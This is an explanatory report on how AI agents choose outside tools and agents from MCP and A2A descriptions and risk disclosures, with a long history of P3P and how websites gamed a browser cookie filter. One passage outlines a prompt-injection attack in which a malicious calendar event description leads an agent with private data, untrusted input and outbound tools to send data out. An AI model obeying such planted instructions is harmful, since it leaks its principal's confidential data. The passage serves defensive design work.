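# How AI agents choose other AI services from machine-readable risk disclosures

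## How one AI agent comes to use another

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions such as running code, querying databases and sending messages. Many agents do part of their work by calling software that somebody else runs. A coding agent may call a security scanner, and a research agent may pay for a company's filings or pass a hard question to a stronger model. A buyer agent is an agent that selects an outside service like these and uses or pays for it on someone's behalf. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The provider is whoever offers the service, which may be a tool, a model or another agent.

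The buyer agent usually knows a service only through the provider's description of it. Some descriptions state risks, for instance that a tool can delete files or that a translation service keeps its customers' documents. A risk disclosure is a statement of this kind in a fixed format that software can act on. It is self-declared if the provider offers no outside evidence for it. Whether a buyer agent can choose well from such disclosures depends partly on the selection process, much of which follows two open standards.

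### The two standards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools that other people run, through a program called an MCP server. The application asks the server for a list of tools and receives, for each one, a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema of the inputs it takes. The provider may add tool annotations, which are optional yes-or-no hints about behaviour, such as whether the tool only reads data. The application passes this material to its language model. If the model picks a tool, the application sends the server the tool's name and inputs, and the server returns a result. The protocol's maintainers describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself. The standard is very widely used. When it released the current version in July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team reported close to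 half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, though downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated systems fetch the same kit many times.

Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026 with support from more than 150 organisations, according to Ghumare's builder's guide *A2A v1.0* (2026). An A2A agent describes itself in an agent card, a JSON file (structured text that programs can parse) at a fixed path on the provider's domain. The card gives the agent's name, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The buyer agent sends a task, follows it through states such as "working" and "completed", and collects the output. It doesn't see which model the other agent runs on, what that agent remembers or which tools it calls. Those tools may well include MCP tools, since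 one agent can use both standards.

Under either standard, the model that makes the choice sees the description but never the code behind it. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) lists the information available to the model as the server's name, the tool's name, the description and the inputs. The researchers also gathered this information for 367,174 MCP tools, including 169 records named send_email that had 78 different sets of inputs. If one of those tools also copied every message to a third party, a model choosing among them could not see this unless the provider had written it down.

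### From task to result

A person or another program gives the buyer agent a task that it cannot do alone or would do badly. To find candidates, the agent may fetch the card from an address it already has, or it may search a registry, which is a public or private directory of tools or agents. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* describes a working example in which a client looks up an A2A agent in Google's Agent Registry, gets its address and calls it.

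Paid services also have directories, such as Bazaar, which is run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Bazaar's contents with actual payments. In June 2026 it held 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, but these led to only 811 distinct payees. Two bulk publishers accounted for more than three quarters of the listings. When the researchers contacted the 910 hosts behind the listings, 474 still answered with a live request for payment. Being listed in a directory is therefore weak evidence that a service works, and it doesn't show how the service behaves.

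A large registry holds more than a model can usefully read, so search software first ranks the descriptions by how well they match the request and passes the top few to the model. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each description takes up roughly 200 tokens (word fragments), so a list of 100 tools uses 20,000 tokens before the model reaches the request. List length also affects accuracy. In the paper's test, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time from lists whose length varied with the query, and 87.1% of the time from lists that always held five. This matters for risk disclosure because a ranking by fit with the request does little for a provider who has written a careful statement about data retention, and may drop that provider before the model has read anything.

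The model then reads the shortlisted descriptions alongside the request and picks a service. According to the A2A Project, client agents use the card to judge whether the other agent suits the task, how to phrase requests to it and how to connect securely. Ghumare advises builders that the sample requests in a card are "closer to product copy than to documentation", because a routing agent reads the skills section when deciding where to send work.

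The buyer agent then calls the service, sending its request and whatever data the task requires. This is when confidential material leaves the principal's control. The result enters the model's context (the text it is working from), and the agent continues, perhaps by calling something else.

Some services charge for each call. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes the sequence under x402, the most widely adopted of four emerging standards for payments by agents. The server answers the first request with a price. The buyer agent signs an authorisation and repeats the request. An intermediary called the facilitator then checks the signature and settles the payment on a blockchain. Payment is nearly always in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

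### Where people are absent

People set the task and decide beforehand which servers the agent can reach and how much it can spend. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer loads a wallet with an allowance and the agent spends from it without seeking approval for each purchase. The agent normally chooses services unattended too. According to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), it fetches a card, parses it and decides whether to call the service "all without human review".

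The natural point for a person to review an agent's choice is just before the call. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers write that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to refuse the call, which in technical standards is a strong recommendation but not a requirement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls by agents built on the company's models. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them, and for 67% of those on the most complex tasks. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped watching. But these figures come from one company in late 2025 and early 2026, and almost half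 of the calls were for software engineering. "In the loop" is also a loose measure, because a person who approves a tool call has not necessarily read the tool's description or compared it with the alternatives. For x402 payments, Hodge finds no review between the agent's signature and the settlement.

### What a provider can state

A provider can state what a service can do, what harm it may do, and what evidence supports either claim. For example, "Translates contracts from German into English" is a statement of capability, while "Keeps customer documents for 30 days" is a risk disclosure. Evidence for either could be an audit report, a test result or a signed record of which software is running.

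Current formats have plenty of room for describing an agent's capabilities but little for describing possible harm or data handling. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list the 14 fields of the version 1.0 agent card, eight of which are compulsory. The fields cover identity, skills, addresses, file formats and login methods, and none is reserved for possible harm or for what happens to the data. A provider can mention these in the free-text description, but the buyer agent's model then has to find and interpret the relevant sentence, whereas a program could check a dedicated field. MCP has annotations for a few kinds of behaviour, but its maintainers tell applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

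Agent cards make the least provision for evidence. A card may carry a cryptographic signature that lets a buyer agent confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it since. But a correctly signed card can still contain false claims, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out. The three kinds of statement are also easy to confuse in free text. For example, "secure translation" sounds like a statement about risk but commits the provider to nothing in particular. Until somebody reads the audit, "independently audited" is also only the provider's own claim, though it sounds like evidence.

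An invented case makes the difference concrete. A company asks its buyer agent to have 10,000 confidential contracts translated, and the shortlist comes down to three providers, all of which describe their translation skills in much the same terms:

- Provider A charges $1,000 and declares that it keeps no data.
- Provider B charges $1,300 and declares that it keeps data for 30 days.
- Provider C charges $1,600, declares that it keeps no data and has an outside audit.

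An agent that takes every statement at face value will choose A, which is the cheapest and claims the best possible retention policy, but only A's own word supports that claim. B looks worst on retention, although a provider has little reason to invent such an admission. C's higher price buys extra assurance only if the audit examined what happens to customers' documents and the agent or its principal can confirm that it did.

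### Practice and prospect in late 2026

Models routinely choose tools by their descriptions, as they do whenever they have to pick one of several MCP tools. Public delegation between agents that have never dealt with each other is much less common. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains and found only 310 public agent cards, though a survey of that kind misses whatever companies run internally.

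Agents do pay for AI services in very small amounts, but the payment counts overstate how much they trade. Grigera Naón reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than ten cents, and the purchases included live data, software checks and help from more capable AI models. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on the same blockchain, worth $44.1 million in total, up to June 2026. In 21% of them, the payer paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. Facilitators cover the network fees, so anyone can inflate their apparent activity with such payments for almost nothing. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a named service. Independent trade may be worth far more, up to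 about $20.3 million, because many recipients are unidentified.

Even an independent payment may not come from an AI agent, since an ordinary scheduled script leaves the same record. Hodge, writing for the analytics firm TRM Labs, removed the obviously artificial traffic on three blockchains and then applied a strict and a permissive test to the remaining $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of it appeared to come from agents, whose current spending he estimates at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. His tests count a wallet as an agent's only if the prices it pays vary, so they may miss agents that buy one thing repeatedly. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts about 2.2 million agent-type payments a month after excluding two repetitive loops, though the company concedes that a ledger cannot show whether an AI controls a wallet. These counts use different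 definitions and cannot be reconciled exactly, but none of them is evidence of a large market. They also cover only x402, the only one of the four standards whose full volume is publicly visible. Agents' spending through company accounts and monthly invoices is unknown.

AI agents rarely choose and pay for a service because of its stated risk, and the practice is still mostly hypothetical. Tests of agents as buyers have focused on more basic problems. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models real USDC to spend with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The best three models completed 79 of 80 payment tasks, but nine of the 12 fell for a seller's trap at least once. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. (The researchers work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway used for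 the tests.) The sellers differed in their prices and in what they delivered, and an agent could protect itself by checking a quote against the list price or looking through its receipts. What a seller might do with the client's data was not a factor in the choice.

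## Deciding which risks providers must disclose

A buyer agent can weigh what a provider may do with a client's data only if the provider has disclosed it somewhere software can find it. The agent's developer therefore has to decide which disclosures to ask providers for. Existing formats are a good starting point because providers are more likely to fill in fields that other customers also read. The most widely used of these formats is MCP's tool annotations.

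### MCP's four hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had tool annotations since its March 2025 revision. They consist of a display title and four hints. The table shows what a client (the application that calls the tool) should assume when the provider omits a hint, and what it might do when the hint is present. The examples of use come from a March 2026 post on the MCP blog.

| Hint | Question | Assumed if missing | Possible use |
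|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation dialog if yes |
| destructiveHint | If the tool makes changes, can they destroy something? | Yes | Warn the user before the call |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same inputs? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool deal with outside entities? | Yes | Examine the output for untrusted content |

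A client that follows the worst-case defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that can change things, destroy things and reach outside systems, and that may do damage if called twice. This gives providers of harmless tools a reason to annotate them, but not providers of destructive tools, because such a client treats a destructive tool the same way whether or not its provider declares the danger. Providers of destructive tools may even benefit from leaving out the annotations, because the maintainers concede that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

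None of the four hints covers confidentiality, so a translation service that stores every contract for ten years could truthfully give the same values as one that stores nothing.

The designers also disagreed about whether such hints were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote during the review that the information would be very useful "if it could be trusted", but he wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The compromise was to call all the annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them, based on the information it has about the server. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification makes the warning about untrusted servers a "MUST", so a client that trusts hints from an untrusted server violates the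 standard.

That works well enough inside a company that runs its own servers. It is much less useful to a buyer agent comparing unfamiliar providers, because the agent most needs the hints for providers it has the least reason to believe. However, Spahr-Summers's objection is weaker for unfavourable values, since a provider gains little by falsely declaring that its tool deletes files.

The hints have mostly affected what happens after an agent has picked a tool. They are most often used to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. According to the same post, as of March 2026 no MCP client let users filter tools by their hints, and most clients treated any installed server as trusted. The closest thing to a filter was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on. Developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as a nuisance and rely on sandboxes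 (closed environments that limit what software can reach), while companies want a richer set of annotations.

Five proposals for additions were open that month. Two were fairly broad drafts, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations" and "Comprehensive Tool Annotations for Governance/UX". People from GitHub and OpenAI wrote the first after running into gaps while using MCP in production. The other three proposals were at an earlier stage, and each would have added one hint: unsafeOutputHint, secretHint or trustedHint.

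None of the five proposals had become part of MCP by late November 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of changes in the July revision, has no entry on annotations, and the MCP index of accepted and final proposals includes none of the five. An interest group is now studying the subject. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists four active drafts: the two broad ones, one on models' preferences and one on "preflight checks". A preflight check would let a client ask which hints apply to a particular call, so that a tool that can both read and delete files need not be treated as destructive when it only reads. The charter omits the three single-hint proposals. They may have gone dormant, which happens under MCP rules after 180 days without a sponsor, though a new sponsor could revive them. In late November the MCP site still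 listed the group's original open questions, including whether any more fixed hints are worth standardising. Builders can reasonably plan on having only the existing four hints for some time.

### How many tools carry the hints

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted the hints on 98,291 tools. They copied the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their tool lists. Of these servers, 4,838 listed at least one tool. The researchers did not call any of the tools.

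Only 26.0% of the tools carried no hint, but much of this coverage came from one publisher's template. The publisher, listed as io.github.pipeworx-io, accounted for 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on every one of them. Its template marks a tool as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world. Without that publisher, the share with no hint rises to 47.2%. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the presence of a hint is weak evidence that anybody chose its value.

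The destructive hint is the one most directly about harm, but it is less informative than its frequency suggests. Providers set it on 65.8% of the tools, most of which are also marked read-only, and the hint has no meaning on a read-only tool. Only 12.9% of all tools have a destructive hint that applies, and providers declare a destructive operation on only 3.1%. Both figures stay about the same without the dominant publisher. The census recorded only what providers declared, which may not match a tool's code, so the number of tools that can actually destroy something is unknown.

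*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found lower coverage, with no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 active ones that users install on their own machines through npm, a distribution system for JavaScript software. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairs or login details, and 195 started. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, only 41.5% of tools had no hints, so a builder who tests an agent on well-known servers will overestimate how often tools elsewhere have them.

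The census and the sample don't contradict each other. The census covers servers that providers host, while the sample covers packages that users install, and there is no reason to expect the two groups to be annotated at the same rate. One publisher dominates the census but none dominates the sample, so 47.2% is the better comparison, which narrows the gap from 33 percentage points to about 12. Chance may explain part of the remaining gap. Of the 194 sampled servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none, so the sample behaves more like 194 observations than 2,766. Its largest server, with 300 tools, could alone shift the result by almost 11 points.

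A buyer agent that rejected every tool without hints would lose roughly half of most publishers' tools. Few of the remaining tools would carry a meaningful destructive hint.

### What other formats can express

A2A's agent cards offer even less, since they have no standard field for risk. Several other formats describe AI systems in more depth, but their designers mostly had auditors or security teams in mind rather than a buyer agent in the middle of a task.

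A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Companies use it, for example, to check whether they run a library with a newly discovered flaw. SPDX and CycloneDX are the best-known formats, and both now cover AI. An AI bill of materials can record which model a translation service runs on and where the training data came from. It records less about what an agent may do with the access its owner has given it. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, give the example of a list that includes a browser library but doesn't show whether the agent can send an email without approval.

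Dutta and Moharir propose AgentRiskBOM, a format with fields for how independently the agent acts, what its tools can change, which credentials it holds, what it remembers and for how long, when a person must approve an action, and what it logs. For software components and model details, it refers to an existing bill of materials. They tried the format on 13 open-source agents and report that it makes 100% of the applicable risk categories visible, compared with 20.9% for an AI bill of materials and 10.5% for a software one.

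Dutta and Moharir measured the 100% score against their own list of 14 risk categories, and a format designed with those categories in mind could hardly fail. A format passed on a category if it had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. For memory leakage, it needed fields for what the agent stores, how sensitive the data is, how long it stays and whether the agent logs what it writes. The comparison shows that the older formats have no place for such things as approval rules, but not that the list of risks is complete or that providers would fill in the fields honestly. Dutta and Moharir accept that the format depends on accurate declarations.

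They also scored the overall risk of each agent with two different formulas. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave the same label (such as "Moderate" or "High") to only 46% of the agents. A risk label thus depends heavily on the chosen weights. A buyer is better off asking for the underlying facts, such as how many days a service keeps documents, and applying its own weights.

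Unlike the other formats, which describe components or powers, Policy Cards state rules. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that stays with a deployed agent and sets out what it must and must not do. Each rule names an actor, an action, a resource and a condition, and it allows the action, denies it or requires escalation. The card also identifies the jurisdiction and policy version and specifies what the operator must log. It is meant for the agent and its auditors, but a buyer agent could use it too. A rule that denies any transfer of documents to subcontractors is more precise than a line about "secure translation", and the buyer agent could compare it automatically with its principal's requirements, though the card alone would state only how the provider's agent ought to behave.

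The fullest accounts of risk are in model cards and system cards, in which AI developers describe how they tested a model or product and what its weaknesses are. These are also the hardest for software to use. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at Red Hat (2025), reviewed what five large companies publish and found that it had no common structure or format and relied heavily on human writing. The paper proposes giving each known safety hazard an identifier, to complement the CVE numbers that identify security flaws in software. A buyer agent could then look up a hazard and check whether the provider had fixed it, without interpreting pages of prose.

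Better disclosure formats help only if providers fill them in, and even prominent developers leave out a lot. The AI Agent Index, a survey led by Leon Staufer at Cambridge, covers 30 leading agents and draws on public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents and no third-party testing data for 23.

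The missing information is concentrated in safety, which a cautious buyer would check first. The researchers found no public information for about 15% of the 1,350 fields in the Index, but 64% of safety fields for browser agents and 63% for business agents were unreported. Staufer attributes this to many developers documenting only the safety of the underlying language model, although an agent's tools, memory and planning also shape what it does. The products in the Index come from companies worth more than a billion dollars. The Index did not cover small providers in a public registry, which probably disclose less.

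### Writing the list of questions

Because so little is available by default, the builder of a buyer agent has to draw up a list of questions and persuade providers to answer them. In MCP, the answers could go in the _meta field, which every tool definition has in addition to the annotations. Anybody can add entries to this field under their own name, so a company could define an entry for data retention and require its suppliers to complete it. Other people's clients would ignore the entry, but MCP's maintainers recommend trying out an idea this way before proposing it as a standard.

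Jonathan Hefner, one of the maintainers, objected to an early draft of the governance proposal because it wasn't clear to him "exactly how a client would behave differently" after reading the new annotations. The same objection suggests a way to keep a buyer's questionnaire short. The buyer can drop a question if no possible answer would change which service the agent picks or how the agent uses it.

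For the 10,000 confidential contracts in the earlier example, a short list might look like this:

| Question for the translation provider | Form of the answer | Can the buyer check it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the service change or delete our files? | Yes, no or unknown | Partly, by a trial on dummy files |
| For how many days do you keep documents? | A number or unknown | No |
| Which other companies receive them? | A list of names, none or unknown | No |
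| Can the service send data to an address given in the request? | Yes, no or unknown | Partly, from its inputs and a trial |
| Which version do these answers describe, and until when? | A version number and a date | Partly, by comparing version numbers |

Most of these answers are fixed values, so no language model has to read anything the provider wrote. This closes one route for prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that a model obeys as an instruction. P3P, an older format for websites' privacy practices, also relied on fixed values. But fixed values leave out conditions. For example, a provider may delete documents after 30 days but keep a glossary extracted from them indefinitely. The answer "30" is then misleading, even if the provider meant no harm.

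Fixed values also need exact definitions. Under MCP's openWorldHint, "external" may mean outside the company's network or outside the machine, depending on where the server runs, so two honest providers can give different answers about similar tools. For the contracts, the question would have to specify whether logs, backups and extracted text count as documents. Free text can still explain exceptions, but it suits a person reviewing a supplier better than an agent choosing one mid-task.

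Whether the buyer can test a claim matters as much as its wording. A trial on dummy files may expose a tool that deletes data, though a clean result only shows how the tool behaved in that trial. Nobody outside the provider can observe whether it erases stored documents on day 30. MCP's maintainers draw a related distinction between a hint and a contract. When a statement is useful only if it is true, they want the guarantee to come from elsewhere, such as access controls or the environment in which the tool runs. A principal who can cut off a tool's network access has little need for the provider's assurance that the tool sends nothing out. No such control exists over retention once the provider has the documents, so the buyer needs outside evidence, or a law or contract that holds the provider responsible for the statement.

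The table includes "unknown" because MCP's hints have no equivalent. A missing hint might mean that the provider doesn't know the answer, prefers not to give it, or hasn't read that part of the specification. AgentRiskBOM lets a provider mark a field as unknown, not applicable or taken from another document, and a buyer's own format should also keep these separate. For a coding assistant without long-term memory, a question about how long memories last is not applicable. A translation company that answers "unknown" about retention has not checked its own logs or its suppliers'. The buyer must also avoid rewarding ignorance. If its agent ranks "unknown" above "30 days", Provider B in the earlier example would do better by withdrawing its honest answer.

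Answers go out of date, so each one should identify the version of the service it describes. The model's version number is not enough, because, as Dutta and Moharir point out, an agent can gain powers while its model and code stay the same, for instance when its operator connects a new tool, widens its credentials or drops an approval step. They made 33 such changes to the files for their 13 agents, and a comparison program identified every one. That is a good reason to use structured fields, but the program could only catch changes that somebody had written down.

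An expiry date limits how long a buyer relies on an old answer. Policy Cards can carry start and end dates, and their validator rejects a card whose end date comes before its start date. Since July 2026, MCP has required servers to give a freshness period with each list of tools, but this period only sets how long the client may reuse a stored copy of the list. The provider is not promising to keep its practices the same for that long, so a buyer who wants such a promise has to ask for a separate date.

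Even complete and truthful answers describe only one service, while the danger may come from what else the agent can reach. The programmer Simon Willison calls three capabilities that together make data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions hidden in a document. An attacker who controls one document may therefore get an agent with all three capabilities to read private data and send it out. Researchers have demonstrated this with a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, an MCP server for calendars and a tool that runs code.

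In the translation job, the contracts are private and other parties drafted some of them, so the agent already has access to both private data and untrusted content. If somebody then gives it an email tool to announce when the translations are ready, the attack becomes possible, even though no provider has changed its service or described it wrongly.

A provider can't disclose the risk its service creates in combination with others, because it doesn't know what else its customers have connected. It can state whether its own service reads private data, returns material that outsiders may have written, or can send data out. MCP's openWorldHint covers both the risk of bringing in untrusted material and the risk of sending private data out, without distinguishing them. An unsigned draft on what appears to be a preview site of the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes an egressHint that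 would cover sending separately. According to the same draft, the trust and sensitivity proposal would attach labels to a tool's results as well as to its definition. Once sensitive data entered a session, the session's sensitivity could rise but never fall, and a client could require approval for any call that sends data out. Without such labels in the standard, the builder has to label by hand every tool the agent can reach, including those the principal's own company runs.

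## What happened to earlier disclosures read by machines

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) is the closest precedent for risk disclosures that software acts on. More than twenty years ago, websites began using this format, which was meant for browsers, to answer fixed questions about their use of data. A program read each website's answers and made a decision that mattered to the website. P3P has a poor record, and the rule the browser applied is much of the reason.

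### The browser's rule

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted P3P in April 2002. A website could describe its practices in two forms. The full policy was a structured file stating what data the site collected, why, who received it and how long the site kept it. The compact policy was a row of short codes, called tokens, that summarised the site's practices for cookies, the small pieces of data that a site stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognise the visitor later. NOR, for example, meant that the site kept nothing after the current session, and IND meant that it might keep data indefinitely. The W3C specification treated the full policy as authoritative and required sites to write the compact one "in good faith".

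The most important reader of these codes was Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer. Microsoft (2001) announced the default rule in March 2001. It was strictest with third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the site the person is visiting, such as an advertiser with a banner on the page. For each one, the browser took three steps:

1. It looked for a compact policy, and blocked the cookie if there was none.
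2. It searched the policy for an "unsatisfactory" combination of tokens. This meant that the site used personally identifiable information for secondary purposes, or outside the stated purpose, without giving the user a choice. If the browser found such a combination, it blocked the cookie.
3. It accepted every other cookie.

None of these steps tested whether the code made sense. *Token Attempt*, a 2010 Carnegie Mellon University study by Leon, Cranor and colleagues, explains that the browser ignored tokens it didn't recognise and never checked whether the compulsory ones were present. Tokens declared what a site did, so a missing token implied that the site didn't do it. A code with no recognisable tokens therefore amounted to a promise to do nothing with the data.

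| What the site sent with a third-party cookie | What the browser found | Default action |
|---|---|---|
| No code | Nothing to read | Block |
| A true code admitting an unwelcome use | An unsatisfactory combination | Block |
| A false code denying that use | Nothing unsatisfactory | Accept |
| Meaningless text | Nothing unsatisfactory | Accept |

Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) describes a test page with six third-party cookies. The browser blocked the two that had no P3P code, but accepted two with a promise not to track the user and two with undefined text. A site whose real practices the browser would reject was better off sending undefined text than sending no code or an accurate one. Undefined text worked as well as a false promise, without requiring the site to make a specific false statement.

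The same rule would go wrong in the translation job from the earlier sections. Suppose the company's buyer agent rejects any provider that leaves the retention question blank or says it keeps documents, and accepts all others. It would reject Provider B, which declares 30 days, and give the contracts to a provider that answers "see our website".

Human readers, too, could think worse of a site that honestly disclosed its privacy practices than of one that disclosed nothing. *P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) describes a search engine that gave a site a green bird if its P3P policy matched the user's preferences, a red bird if the policy didn't match, and no bird if the site had no policy. Users tended to think worse of sites with a red bird than of sites with no bird, so the researchers replaced the birds with a four-box meter that could also show a partial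 match.

Browsers had a good reason to ignore unknown tokens. Joseph Reagle (2001), then at the W3C, defended the practice with an invented attribute, "P3P_change_our_mind", that would reserve a site's right to change its policy at will. If browsers honoured such additions, any site could cancel its promises by adding a term of its own. But this defence holds only if some promises remain after the browser discards the unknown terms, and Internet Explorer didn't check that any did.

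The standard advised browsers to fetch the full policy when the compact one gave too little information. According to Microsoft's *Internet Explorer Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) Standards Support Document*, no privacy setting made Internet Explorer do so. Users could import a file of their own rules, with one default action for cookies that had no policy and another for cookies that matched no rule. A cautious user could have set both to "reject" and listed the acceptable tokens. However, Leon and colleagues note that the vast majority of users never changed the default settings.

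### What 33,139 sites sent

In August 2010, Leon and colleagues sent a crawler to 55,636 web addresses and collected compact policies from 33,139 of them. Most of the addresses came from the stored results of a privacy search engine. The researchers added the 100 most visited sites, the members of a privacy seal programme and 75 advertising networks. They could not see what the sites did with people's data, so they looked for faults in the policies themselves: undefined tokens, missing required tokens, and tokens that contradicted each other.

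Of the codes checked, 11,176 (34%) had at least one fault. The most common fault, a missing token, affected 6,402 codes. Only 48 of the 100 most visited sites sent a code, and 21 of those 48 sent a faulty one. Six domains that hosted many sites produced about 40% of the faulty codes, so the share with faults falls to 24% when counted by domain.

Internet Explorer's default settings would have allowed the cookies accompanying 98% of the faulty codes and more than 99% of the error-free ones. They would have blocked the cookies accompanying only 381 codes in the collection, 263 of them faulty and 118 error-free. Barely 1% of the sites that sent a code disclosed a practice that the browser would block. Some sites evidently wrote whatever code would get their cookies accepted. Others with unwelcome practices may have sent no code and accepted the blocking, but the study left those out.

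### Accident and intent

Many of the faults look like honest mistakes. Administrators swapped letters, writing TIA for TAI, or used a token from an early draft of the standard. Some declared both that they held no identifiable data and that they collected email addresses, perhaps because they didn't think of an email address as identifying anyone. Sites with certain contradictions of this kind were more likely than most to have posted a full policy, which suggests that they were trying to comply.

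Other codes are hard to explain as mistakes. Amazon's was the single undefined token AMZN, and the film database IMDb sent IMDB. Facebook's entire code in 2009 was HONK. By August 2010 it was DSP LAW, two defined tokens that covered how the company would resolve disputes but not what it did with data.

Copying accounts for much of the rest. The code CAO PSA OUR appeared 2,756 times, nearly a quarter of all the faulty codes. The researchers traced it to Microsoft's support site, which recommended it to developers whose pages lost track of visitors when one site displayed another inside a frame. The code omits the required tokens for retention and type of data. A developer who pasted it in was probably trying to fix a broken page and may not have thought of it as a statement about privacy.

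A second popular code came from a blog published by O'Reilly, a technical publisher, and was advertised as helping a cookie "survive any privacy setting". It appeared 4,360 times and contained none of the faults the researchers tested for, so none of those copies count towards the 34%. When the researchers looked more closely at 30 of the sites that used it, they could find no ordinary privacy policy at 15, and at the other 15 the policy did not properly match the code. The 34% is therefore a minimum for inaccurate codes, and because it includes typing errors, it does not measure how often sites lied.

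Leon and colleagues conclude that some errors were mistakes but that most came from administrators who wanted to avoid the cookie filter and gave no thought to accuracy. They inferred this motive from the codes and did not ask the administrators. The scarcity of full policies supports their conclusion. P3P required every site with a compact policy to post a full one, but Internet Explorer's filter checked only the compact policy when deciding whether to accept cookies. Only 21% of the sites had both. The share was 27% among sites with error-free codes and 10% among those with faulty codes.

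### Google's sentence and the missing enforcement

The best-known code was Google's, which drew wide attention in February 2012. It began "This is not a P3P policy!" and gave the address of a help page. None of its words was a defined token, so Internet Explorer accepted the cookies. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Accuses Google of Bypassing IE Privacy Settings* reports that the head of Microsoft's browser business publicly accused Google of circumventing users' choices. In 2010, google.com had passed the researchers' checks, so Google's code was not among the faults they found.

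Google replied that Microsoft's approach was out of date. According to AdExchanger's *Google responds to Microsoft accusations about bypassing IE privacy setting*, Google called the policy "widely non-operational" and said it was impractical to comply while offering features such as signing in to other websites with a Google account. The complaint had some merit, since thousands of sites were already sending invalid codes and a site that followed the rules could lose functions its users wanted. But Google could have sent no code and accepted the blocking.

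Lorrie Cranor, who had worked on the P3P standard for about seven years, rejected the defence that Google's sentence was plainly not a policy. She argued that P3P is a language for computers and that the site sent the sentence under a header announcing a P3P policy, so to a browser it was a deceptive policy.

In later versions of Internet Explorer, Microsoft added an option, off by default, to reject any code containing an undefined token. This would have stopped Google's sentence and Amazon's AMZN, but not Facebook's DSP LAW or the copied CAO PSA OUR, which used only defined tokens.

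P3P's designers had expected the law to deal with false statements. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, wrote in 1999 that a company that broke a privacy promise made through its server had acted fraudulently, and that "software can't solve this problem", according to Microsoft's account. In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding. But the World Privacy Forum's history of privacy self-regulation, *Many Failures*, found that neither P3P nor any trade association had a way to enforce compliance. After the dispute over Google's code, Cranor wrote that she knew of no regulator that had announced an investigation of a deceptive P3P policy, although private plaintiffs had sued Amazon over its code.

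The W3C ran a free validator that could find syntax errors, but nobody had to use it, and Internet Explorer did not apply the validator's checks. No one routinely compared the codes with what sites did. A site therefore risked little by sending a false code, but its cookies might not work if it sent no code.

Cranor argues that a disclosure standard needs both an incentive to adopt it and a way of enforcing it. Websites won't adopt a standard that brings them no advantage. If browsers or search engines reward adoption, companies gain a reason to misrepresent their practices, and the standard then depends on enforcement. The P3P record supports the claim about incentives well, since sites supplied the part that the browser rewarded. The claim about enforcement is plausible but wasn't tested with P3P, because no regulator tried to enforce it. Leon and colleagues expected that if the browser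 began checking for errors, sites would correct the detectable ones, but that errors that are harder to detect might then increase.

### Keywords for search engines

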